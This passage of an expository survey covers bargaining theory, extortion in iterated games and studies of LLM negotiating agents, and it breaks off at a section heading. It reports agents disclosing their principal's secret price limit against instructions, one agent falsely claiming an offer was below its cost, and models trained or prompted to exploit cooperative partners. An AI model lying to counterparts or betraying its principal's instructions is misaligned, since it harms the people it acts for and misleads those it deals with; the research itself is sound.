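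When students didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one in both the 60-round and 500-round games. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. In those longer games, students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half the extortioners averaged more than 3 points per round, the payoff for constant mutual cooperation.

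People therefore seem to give in to extortion if they have time to learn that cooperating earns them more and don't think a person is treating them unfairly. It is unclear why knowing that the opponent is a computer matters. People may expect less fairness from a machine, or they may see no point in punishing an opponent that won't change its strategy. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people would also give in to a human opponent they knew was following a fixed strategy.

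Incentives can also sustain extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that people continued to extort when the player who finished ahead received a bonus. Ranking AI agents by win rate rewards finishing ahead in much the same way. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that when players had unequal power, some quickly began to exploit others and earned more than non-extortionate players under the same conditions.

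### How language models respond to exploitation

Early LLMs were forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some more often than others. Overall, the models cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

More recent models can retaliate quickly and be slow to resume cooperation. In CoopEval's reputation games, Tewolde and colleagues found that models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared agents' moves with a library of known strategies. Without messages, agents with a neutral persona played like harsh versions of tit-for-tat and returned to cooperation after only 9% of mutual defections, compared with 22% when they could send messages. Retaliation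 protects an agent from exploitation, but an agent that rarely forgives can turn a single mistake into a long run of mutual defection.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight LLMs against the four programs from Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Three were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. The researchers measured how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortioners, and how much less it cooperated after its partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

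| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop in cooperation after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 points | 47 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 points | 9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-following | 7 points | 14 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-following | −12 points | −28 points |

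Llama was the easiest to exploit. It cooperated more with the extortioners than with the generous programs, and more after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Qwen did the opposite and almost stopped cooperating after its partner exploited it. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model, but Olmo, a reasoning model, barely distinguished between the two kinds of opponent. The study covered only five models, so the type may matter less than the particular model.

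The reasoning models' games against extortioners mostly ended near mutual defection, which prevented exploitation but left almost no surplus. Full cooperation with the strong extortioner would have earned a model about 1.9 points per round, compared with 1 from mutual defection. In the reasoning that Jung and colleagues quote, Qwen compared the expected payoffs for the current round and ignored how its move would affect the next one, so it may not have been holding out for fairness as the students had.

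The researchers then reminded Qwen that the best move for one round might not give the highest total score. This raised its extra cooperation with generous programs from 53 to 80 points, while its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly. The same reminder did nothing to stop Llama's compliance.

LLMs can also be the exploiters. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek play 250 games of 30 rounds against simple programs, and tracked its estimate of the opponent's strategy as it reasoned. In one game against a program that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, identified the program's strategy, and defected in the remaining 23.

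The pair's cooperation rate in that game was 62%. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the model would have scored 83 points and the program 14, less than half the 30 points the program would have earned from mutual defection. An extortioner has to leave its partner a small gain only if the partner can stop cooperating. This program would have cooperated without any reward, so the model didn't need an extortion strategy.

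In almost half the rounds against tit-for-tat, which would have rewarded cooperation, the same model ended its reasoning with the wrong conclusion about its opponent's strategy. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and so kept defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds it got wrong, it had considered the right strategy earlier and abandoned it.

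Training can teach a model to exploit a partner that is still learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. When both models learned normally, they settled on mutual defection. In another version, one model updated after every game of 20 rounds, while the other, the "shaper", updated only after a series of five games. The shaper could therefore learn how its play changed the other model's behaviour, and it steered its partner into play it could exploit. As in the evolutionary theory, the side that changed more slowly had the advantage.

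### Selfish strategies in larger groups

In a two-player game, the victim of a defection knows whom to punish. In a large group whose members can't identify the defectors, an agent that stops cooperating in protest also hurts those still cooperating.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They prompted each model to serve either the group or itself, and had it write strategies for three social dilemmas and then turn them into code. The resulting agents played for 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. Each agent could see how many members had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

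The models differed in how much selfish strategies reduced total welfare. In a public goods game, welfare for Claude and GPT fell sharply when the share of group-minded strategies dropped to around 40%. Gemini's welfare held up even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies still cooperated fairly often. Gemini did much worse in large groups sharing a renewable resource, where a group of 64 achieved only half the possible welfare even when all its strategies were group-minded.

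These scores measure the group's total, not how its members divide it. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and everyone shares the result equally, while a free-rider also keeps the 1 point it didn't contribute. If three members of a group of four contribute, each contributor gets 1.5 points and the free-rider gets 2.5. The group achieves 75% of the possible gain over nobody contributing, but half of that gain goes to the free-rider.

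Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. With groups of four, welfare settled at 65% of the possible range in the public goods game and 91% in the resource game. With groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated and welfare fell to 4% and 15%. Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of group-minded agents, whose high earnings led other users to copy them.

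## Bargaining power: outside options, patience and the order of moves

A lopsided split can arise even in a single negotiation. Two rational parties have reason to agree whenever some price benefits both, but the price they settle on depends on what each would lose by refusing or waiting. A buyer who needs the $40 item today and can't get it elsewhere may end up paying $94.

### The Nash bargaining solution

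Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that they know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He didn't model any offers or counteroffers. Instead, he set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

- *Efficiency:* no other available deal is better for both parties.
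- *Symmetry:* if the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- *Independence of units:* changing the units in which one party's satisfaction is expressed doesn't change the deal.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* ruling out deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the deal they choose.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains,

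(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is a party's payoff from the deal and *d* is its disagreement payoff.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then give the two parties a total gain above 2, because some lottery between such a deal and this one would have a product above 1. The next step is to enlarge the set of available deals into a symmetric set that still has no total above 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the parties to choose a gain of 1 each from the larger set. The original set also contains that deal, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires them to choose it there too.

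When the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $100, the product of their gains is highest at a price of $70, where it is 30 × 30 = 900. At $94 it is only 54 × 6 = 324. More generally, Nash showed that when money measures both parties' satisfaction, maximizing this product gives each the same profit.

When people trade without money, a difference between their gains in satisfaction can mean little. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5. But doubling all of Jack's numbers would turn his 5 into 10 without changing the swap, so the numbers don't show that Bill did better.

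A weighted version of the solution drops the symmetry condition. The parties then maximise

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^α × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the first party's bargaining power. When they are dividing money, the first party gets a fraction α of the surplus, so the $94 sale corresponds to a seller with α = 0.9. Some value of α fits any possible split, so the weight doesn't explain anything until a theory says where it comes from.

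### Patience and the first offer

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, bargaining power comes from patience. One party proposes a split. If the other refuses, it makes a counteroffer in the next round, and they alternate until someone accepts. A discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1 measures each party's patience. For a party with a δ of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

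Suppose party 1 would keep a share *x* when it makes the proposal, and party 2 would keep a share *y* when it does. Each proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting for its own turn:

1 − *x* = δ₂*y*  and  1 − *y* = δ₁*x*

Solving these two equations gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the seller moves first and has a discount factor of 0.9 to the buyer's 0.7, she gets 0.3 / 0.37, or about 81% of the surplus. In the $60 trade she asks for $88.65, which leaves the buyer a gain of $11.35. If he refused, he could propose $83.78 in the next round and gain $16.22. But a gain one round later is worth only 70% as much to him, or $11.35, so he may as well accept now.

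| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share if she goes first | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $71.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | $80.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 81% | $88.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 90% | $93.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | $56.22 |

In every row, the buyer accepts the first offer, so the agreement rate and efficiency are both 100% whether the seller takes 27% of the surplus or 90%. How much the buyer and seller would lose by waiting determines the price, even though neither of them waits.

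The order of moves matters less than patience here. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7, letting the buyer go first lowers the price by only about $5. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks to zero. Each party's share then depends only on how quickly the two discount the future, which explains the weight α. If the buyer's gains lose value twice as fast as the seller's, the buyer gets a third of the surplus.

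Small differences can have much larger effects if waiting costs a fixed amount. Suppose each round of delay costs the seller $1 and the buyer $2, and the seller makes the first offer. She then gets the entire $60. If the costs are swapped, she gets only $1. The model can also fail to predict a particular division. When two players divide a dollar in whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

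### One offer and no reply

If the buyer's discount factor is zero, a later deal is worth nothing to him and the formula gives the first proposer everything. The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where the rules allow only one offer. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer can keep almost everything.

Osborne's (2018) lecture notes, *ECO2030*, change this game one step at a time. If the responder can make a single counteroffer and neither side loses anything by waiting, the positions reverse. The responder takes everything because she can wait to make the last offer, which the first proposer can't counter. If payoffs lose value with delay, the responder accepts a share equal to her discount factor, so at 0.7 she gets 70% and the first proposer gets 30%.

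In laboratory experiments, people proposing a split typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and people responding reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time. The $94 price gives the buyer 10% of the surplus, so many people would refuse it even though refusing costs them $6. If buyers always accept $70 but refuse $94 more than 44% of the time, even a selfish seller earns more by asking for $70. An agent that only maximises its principal's profit in the current deal lacks this protection, because it would accept $94, and a seller who knows this has no reason to ask for less.

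### When the seller can sell elsewhere

Suppose another buyer has offered the seller $80 for the $40 item. Two standard ways of predicting the price now give different answers.

One way to model the outside option is to treat it as the seller's disagreement payoff in the Nash solution. She would gain $40 by selling elsewhere, so a deal with the first buyer adds only $20 to what the two would have without it. They split this $20 equally, so the price is $90.

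The other is to add a walk-away option to the alternating-offers model, so that the seller can leave after hearing an offer. Two very patient parties would settle near $70 if nobody else wanted the item. But the seller can get $80 by leaving, so the buyer has to raise his offer to $80, and that becomes the price. He doesn't have to go higher, because she can't do better by leaving or by holding out. If she held out, the buyer would pay slightly more to avoid another round of delay, but not enough to make up for her wait.

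The difference lies in how the talks end. Osborne compares the walk-away model with one in which chance may end the talks after any refusal, leaving the seller to sell to the other buyer for $80. At a price of $80, a collapse would cost her nothing and the first buyer $20, so she could risk one by pushing for more. At $90, a collapse would cost each of them $10, so neither has the stronger position. But if the talks end only when the seller chooses to leave, her threat to leave is not credible at any price above $80.

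| Seller's other offer | Price if chance can end the talks | Price if only the seller can end them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70.00 | $70 |
| $55 | $77.50 | $70 |
| $80 | $90.00 | $80 |

These prices assume that both parties are very patient and that the risk of collapse is small. An outside offer of $55 makes no difference in the walk-away model, because the seller already does better by staying. In the model where talks can collapse, the offer raises the price even though she hopes never to use it.

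The Nash solution is compatible with either prediction, as long as the disagreement payoffs match the situation. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very weak, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk of breakdown. If it comes from impatience, the disagreement payoff is what the parties earn while they keep bargaining, which is nothing in this sale, and the outside option only sets a minimum payoff for the party that holds it.

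*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the walk-away prediction performed well compared with the older method, which treats outside options as disagreement payoffs. The result favours $80 over $90 when the parties control whether they leave.

The $80 price also assumes that the other buyer's offer is fixed. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who has to bargain with both buyers and chooses whom to approach in each round. If the second buyer values the item at $80, the usual prediction is still a sale to the first buyer at about $80. But Abreu and Manea prove that any price from $70 to $100 can occur in equilibrium if the parties' behaviour depends on what has already happened.

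The price can fall towards $70 if the seller usually returns to whichever buyer has just turned her down, because the two buyers then barely compete. It can rise towards $100 if the first buyer expects that refusing would send the seller into long, fruitless talks with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the $80 prediction by excluding extreme versions of both patterns. A seller's bargaining power therefore depends both on having a second buyer and on how she uses that buyer.

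### When both sides want a fair deal

Unequal outcomes can also arise between agents that are both trying to be fair. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a different rule from Nash's. It replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the condition that, roughly, better options for a party should never leave it worse off. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

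In the simple sale, either party could gain at most $60, so both rules give a price of $70. If the buyer still values the item at $100 but has only $76 to spend, the seller can gain at most $36, while the buyer can still gain up to $60. The Nash solution stays at $70, because the budget rules out only prices the parties wouldn't have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls to $62.50, where the seller gains $22.50 and the buyer $37.50, each 62.5% of their maximum.

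Neither rule favours a party for being the buyer or the seller. But if the seller's agent insists on $70 and the buyer's agent insists on $62.50, they lose the entire $60 surplus over a difference of $7.50. If one gives way, the more stubborn agent sets the price.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in agents trained separately, as they might be if two companies each built their own negotiator. In one of their games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player A gets 4 points and player B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

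An agent that wants the largest total should choose Bach, while one that wants to help the worse-off player should choose Stravinsky. The Nash solution is to toss a shared coin, which gives A an average of 3 points and B an average of 1.5. Impartiality often leaves more than one defensible answer, though it does exclude some outcomes. For example, no impartial standard would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

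The researchers trained some agents with a method that accounts for how the other player learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that pursues a chosen standard of fairness and punishes departures from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had the same standard of fairness and much worse if their standards differed. In a more complicated coin game, some of the tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's different standard of fairness for defection and punished it.

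Stastny and colleagues then gave agents several acceptable standards and let them switch when a partner was following a different one. Coordination now failed only when two agents had no standard in common, but a flexible agent that met a rigid one followed the rigid agent's standard. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, a flexible player A gets 2 points instead of a possible 4 when its partner accepts only Stravinsky, and a flexible player B gets 1 instead of a possible 2 when its partner accepts only Bach.

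In either case, the two agents can coordinate in every round once the flexible one has switched. A measure of cooperation would show complete success, while the less flexible agent would always get its preferred outcome, even if it never set out to exploit anyone. These were small agents that knew each other's payoffs. Agents without that knowledge would also have to work out whether a demand reflects a different standard or greed.

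### Do language models respond to bargaining power?

An LLM agent loses nothing by waiting, so any impatience it shows comes from its instructions or its training. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such instructions change prices as Rubinstein's model predicts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, played both buyer and seller.

When neither agent knew the other's reservation price, they closed 91.8% of the deals that could benefit both sides. On average, the price differed from the midpoint by about 8.7% of the surplus. The researchers then told both agents each other's reservation prices and always let the seller make the first offer. If the two are equally patient, Rubinstein's formula gives the seller more than half of the surplus, and this share doesn't depend on the size of the surplus. The seller's share was roughly constant once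 the surplus reached $1,000. It averaged 63% when the prompts told both agents to be patient, and 78% when they told both agents they were busy and wanted to close quickly.

The formula also predicts that impatience on both sides helps whoever goes first. The observed shares imply discount factors of 0.59 for the "patient" agents and 0.28 for the "busy" ones. But Deng and colleagues calculated these factors from the prices instead of setting them in advance. They also gave both sides the same instructions about patience, so the experiment can't show whether the more patient party gets more. A buyer that gives in too easily to a high opening offer would produce a similar pattern. The seller's advantage almost vanished when only the buyer knew the other side's reservation price.

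Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, varied the buyer's and seller's bargaining power separately. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both sides, negotiated over a house. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so a sale created a surplus of $10,000. In an initial comparison with neither side favoured, people settled at a median of $230,000, an even split. The median was $225,000 for two of the models, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, so the buyer got between 65% and 100% of the surplus.

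The researchers then rewrote the prompts to create six scenarios. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no urgency, while a weak seller wanted to sell in a recession "come what may". A strong buyer had several other houses to choose from and no deadline. A weak buyer had new children, a spouse pressing for a move and no other house in view. The reservation prices stayed the same throughout. At the median prices, the seller received these shares of the surplus:

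| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 75% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| Weak seller | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong buyer | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weak buyer | 88% | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Both strong | 50% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Both weak | 88% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

None of the models got a higher price for the strong seller than for the weak one. Three of them reached the same price in both cases, and o4-mini got a far higher price for the weak seller, who was desperate to sell. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers paid less when they were strong than when they were weak. Shah and colleagues also found that o4-mini's buyers conceded fastest when they had the advantage.

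Poor reasoning about bargaining doesn't explain all of this. The prompts gave no price for the strong side's alternatives, and in the walk-away model an alternative matters only if it beats the deal on offer. Time pressure should still have mattered. The prompts for strong and weak buyers also set the same target of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, which probably explains some of the extreme opening offers. The study had no human results for the six scenarios, so it doesn't show how much better people would have done.

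Removing information about the house and the market often moved the price more than changing either side's power did. The results in the table come from prompts that included a description of the house and recent sales nearby. When Shah and colleagues removed this information, the median price fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios for both GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. Across the four models, 17 of the 24 medians were $225,000, the price at which the buyer gets all the gains from the deal. Strong and weak sellers got identical prices from every model.

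For three of the four models, the identity of the model negotiating predicted the split better than which side was stronger. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the split also depended heavily on the model's maker. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for that. Larger or more recent models may respond more sensibly to bargaining power. An agent that ignores bargaining power can waste a strong position. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, a seller with a house in high demand typically got $225,000, which was the least she would accept and the same price as a seller who had to sell.

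## What each side knows about the other

A seller with a patient principal and a second buyer waiting can still settle for $70 because she doesn't know that the first buyer would pay $100. In real sales, each side usually knows only its own reservation price, whereas in most bargaining models both sides know each other's.

Information about the other side can help the parties find a deal that benefits both, and it can help one of them take more of the gain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls the first use "value discovery" and the second "value capture". The same fact can serve both purposes. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay up to $100 knows that a sale is possible, and also that she can ask for $99.

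### How a known limit becomes a price

Suppose the seller can make one offer, which the buyer must take or leave. Her cost is still $40, and buyers' values are spread evenly between $40 and $140. If she knows only this range and offers a price *p*, a fraction (140 − *p*) / 100 of buyers will accept, and she gains *p* − 40 from each of those sales. Her average gain is highest at $90, where half the buyers accept. If she knows each buyer's value, she can set each price a dollar below that value.

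| | Seller knows only the range | Seller knows each buyer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Price for a buyer with a value of $100 | $90 | $99 |
| Agreement rate | 50% | 99% |
| Efficiency | 75% | almost 100% |
| Buyers' share of the realised surplus | 33% | 2% |

The informed seller makes more deals, and the outcome is more efficient, because she no longer prices anyone out. She also takes nearly all the gains from trade. As in the ultimatum game, this works only if buyers accept a gain of $1.

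An agent can reveal its principal's limit to the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent asking $15,000 for a used car, with instructions not to reveal that the owner would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take, the agent answers $12,000.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much an agent can lose by revealing its principal's limit. The test simulated refund disputes, rental deposits and private sales against a scripted opponent that offers exactly that limit once it learns it. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the surplus that a loyal agent could have obtained. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, its share fell to zero. The 17 open-weight language models tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. The scripted opponent is a worst case, because LLM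 agents often fail to use what they know. In tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed side ended up with less than half the surplus.

An agent may reveal its limit without ever stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. If the agent's offers rise in large steps and then level off, the insurer can estimate the budget.

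### More agreements, less even splits

Erdogan and colleagues tested how disclosure changes outcomes for ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, they had each model play against copies of itself and prompted every agent to maximise its own gain.

In the bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. The researchers chose 15 combinations of cost and value between 20 and 100, all of which left room for a profitable sale. Each combination came up twice, once with the seller making the first offer and once with the buyer. The agents took turns for two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. There were three levels of information:

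- **Least:** each agent knew its own reservation price and the range from which the other's came.
- **Coarse:** each agent also knew that some price would benefit both.
- **Full:** both agents knew the exact cost and value.

The researchers scored each deal with the normalised Nash score, which multiplies the two parties' gains and scales the result so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. The $94 sale would score 0.36. For two of the models, full information produced more agreements and much less even ones:

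| Model | Message limit | Agreement rate, coarse | Agreement rate, full | Score among agreements, coarse | Score among agreements, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 70% | 93.3% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Full disclosure led to more deals, but not enough to make up for the worse splits. Grok 4.7's average score, counting failed negotiations as zero, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Agreement rates alone would make full disclosure look like a clear improvement.

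Grok's agents proposed fairer prices under full information than under coarse information, but they didn't settle on those offers. The most balanced offer in each negotiation scored 0.97 on average under full information, up from 0.79 under coarse information.

The side that opened the bargaining took most of the surplus. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did. Sellers averaged 58% across both orders, which looks close to even.

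Much of this advantage comes from the rules. Every message limit was an even number, so the agent that opened also had the last chance to make an offer. Waiting carried no penalty, so a selfish opener who knew the other side's limit could wait and make that last offer an ultimatum.

GPT-5.1 often seems to have done this. In six-message games, its agents reached the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations under full information, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse information. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer. The same happened in 2 of the 5 under coarse information, but five negotiations are too few for a reliable comparison.

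The effect is clearest in the two-message game because it allows only one offer. Full information raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share from 68.8% to 97.3% when they made the offer, but cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when they responded to the buyer's offer.

Information is of little use to a party that can't make an offer. In another version, only one side learned the exact figures. When sellers made the single offer, those who knew the exact figures gained more on average than those with coarse information, for all ten models. When buyers made the offer, knowing the exact figures left sellers no better off for nine of the ten.

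### When full information leads to fairer deals

Other models used the same information to reach more balanced agreements when they could exchange more messages. Under full information, extending the bargaining from two messages to six raised Claude Opus 5.5's score among agreements from 0.24 to 0.92. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.06 to 0.83, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna's from 0.02 to 0.83. The opener still had the last offer in the longer games, so these models could have held out as Grok 4.7 did.

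With six messages, full information raised the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. One possible reason for the improvements is that an agent can't aim for the midpoint without knowing both reservation prices.

Information can also change what people consider a reasonable split. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews and extends a series of bargaining experiments. In the early experiments, two people divided lottery tickets that gave each a chance of winning their own prize. When neither knew the other's prize, they split the tickets about equally. When both knew, the person with the smaller prize wanted more than half the tickets and often got them. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) then aimed to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew.

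Full information helps most when the surplus is small, because the agents may otherwise miss the narrow range of prices that would benefit both. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6, and each knew only its own figure. The buyer offered 25, and the seller falsely replied that this was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26, but the seller refused again and they made no deal.

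Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the surplus was 15 or less, full information raised the average Nash score for every pairing. When it was above 35, full information lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.28 for the pairings that included GPT-5.1. Large surpluses are easier to find without full information, and they leave more to compete over.

### Counteroffers that shrink the total

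In a trade with several goods, unlike a negotiation over price alone, taking a larger share can shrink the surplus.

Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 30 and each Y at 70, while B values each X at 70 and each Y at 30. If A trades two Xs for B's two Ys, each gains 80. But if B proposes this trade, A can counter by offering only one X for the two Ys. A would then gain 110 and B would gain 10. The total gain falls from 160 to 120, but B is still better off accepting than not trading.

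Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer, meaning one that increases the proposer's gain but reduces the total gain compared with the offer it replaces. In their trading game, agents with coarse information knew which good the other agent preferred, and agents with full information knew the other agent's exact values. In the example, A can tell from the ranking alone that swapping equal quantities helps both sides, but it needs B's exact values to know that B would still gain by giving up two Ys for one X.

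The researchers ran 90 two-good markets at each level of information, with up to eight messages per negotiation. The table shows the total gains as a percentage of the maximum for four of the models:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trade from the ranking, so they had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more.

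In a third of the markets, agent B could gain more from extraction than agent A could. In these markets, full information raised the number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. With GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5% of it, about twice as much.

Counting these counteroffers isn't enough to judge the outcome. GPT-6 Luna made more of them under full information in every type of market, yet its total gains rose because the agents also found better trades.

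Knowing the other side's exact values helped more as the trades became more complicated. With ten goods, full information increased total gains for nine of the ten models and barely changed them for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's total gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Conversation can partly replace disclosure. In some two-good markets, increasing the number of messages from two to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents knew only their own values, compared with 2.8 points under full information.

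### When both sides ask for too much

In the auction experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others' prices. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

If a seller whose cost is $40 and a buyer who values the item at $100 know each other's limits, she might ask for $90 while he bids $50, each trying to capture most of the $60 surplus. Neither can make a second offer, so the sale fails and they lose the entire surplus.

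Full information reduced total gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with knowing only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, and the agents would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable match had led to a trade.

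Claude Opus 5.5 split the surplus almost evenly in the longer bargaining games, so a model that shares well in one setting can still lose a third of the surplus in another. An agreement rate would at least reflect the failed trades in the auction, but in the bargaining game it rose as the splits got worse.

Each model played only 30 bargaining games and 30 auctions per condition. The confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. Erdogan and colleagues also chose markets with particular features and gave every agent exact values and a clear goal. A real principal may not know the most she would pay, or may change her mind during the talks.

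### Giving the information to a mediator

Parties often withhold information that would help them both if shared. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the disclosing party risks being exploited. A trusted third party might use the information to find a better deal without passing it on.

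Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of their two-good markets. A third copy of the model acted as mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

The mediator came close to the maximum total when it had exact values. Agents negotiating directly on the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. They also did better than the mediator when information was limited, because they could learn from each other's messages while the mediator had to guess. The mediator had a different goal and different rules from the negotiators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who held the information. Maximising the total also doesn't guarantee an even split, because each side will accept any trade that leaves it better off.

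Yang and Nyarko tried a similar idea with 344 people negotiating the sale of a web domain. In one group, after a pair had reached a deal, an LLM interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised contract. The revision took effect only if both accepted, which happened 87% of the time.

The timing makes disclosure less risky. A buyer with an urgent product launch has reason to hide her deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can reveal the deadline and they can arrange a quick transfer. The LLM's proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. The procedure lets people find further gains without renegotiating the price, but it tends to leave a lopsided price in place.

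### Private information in a supply chain

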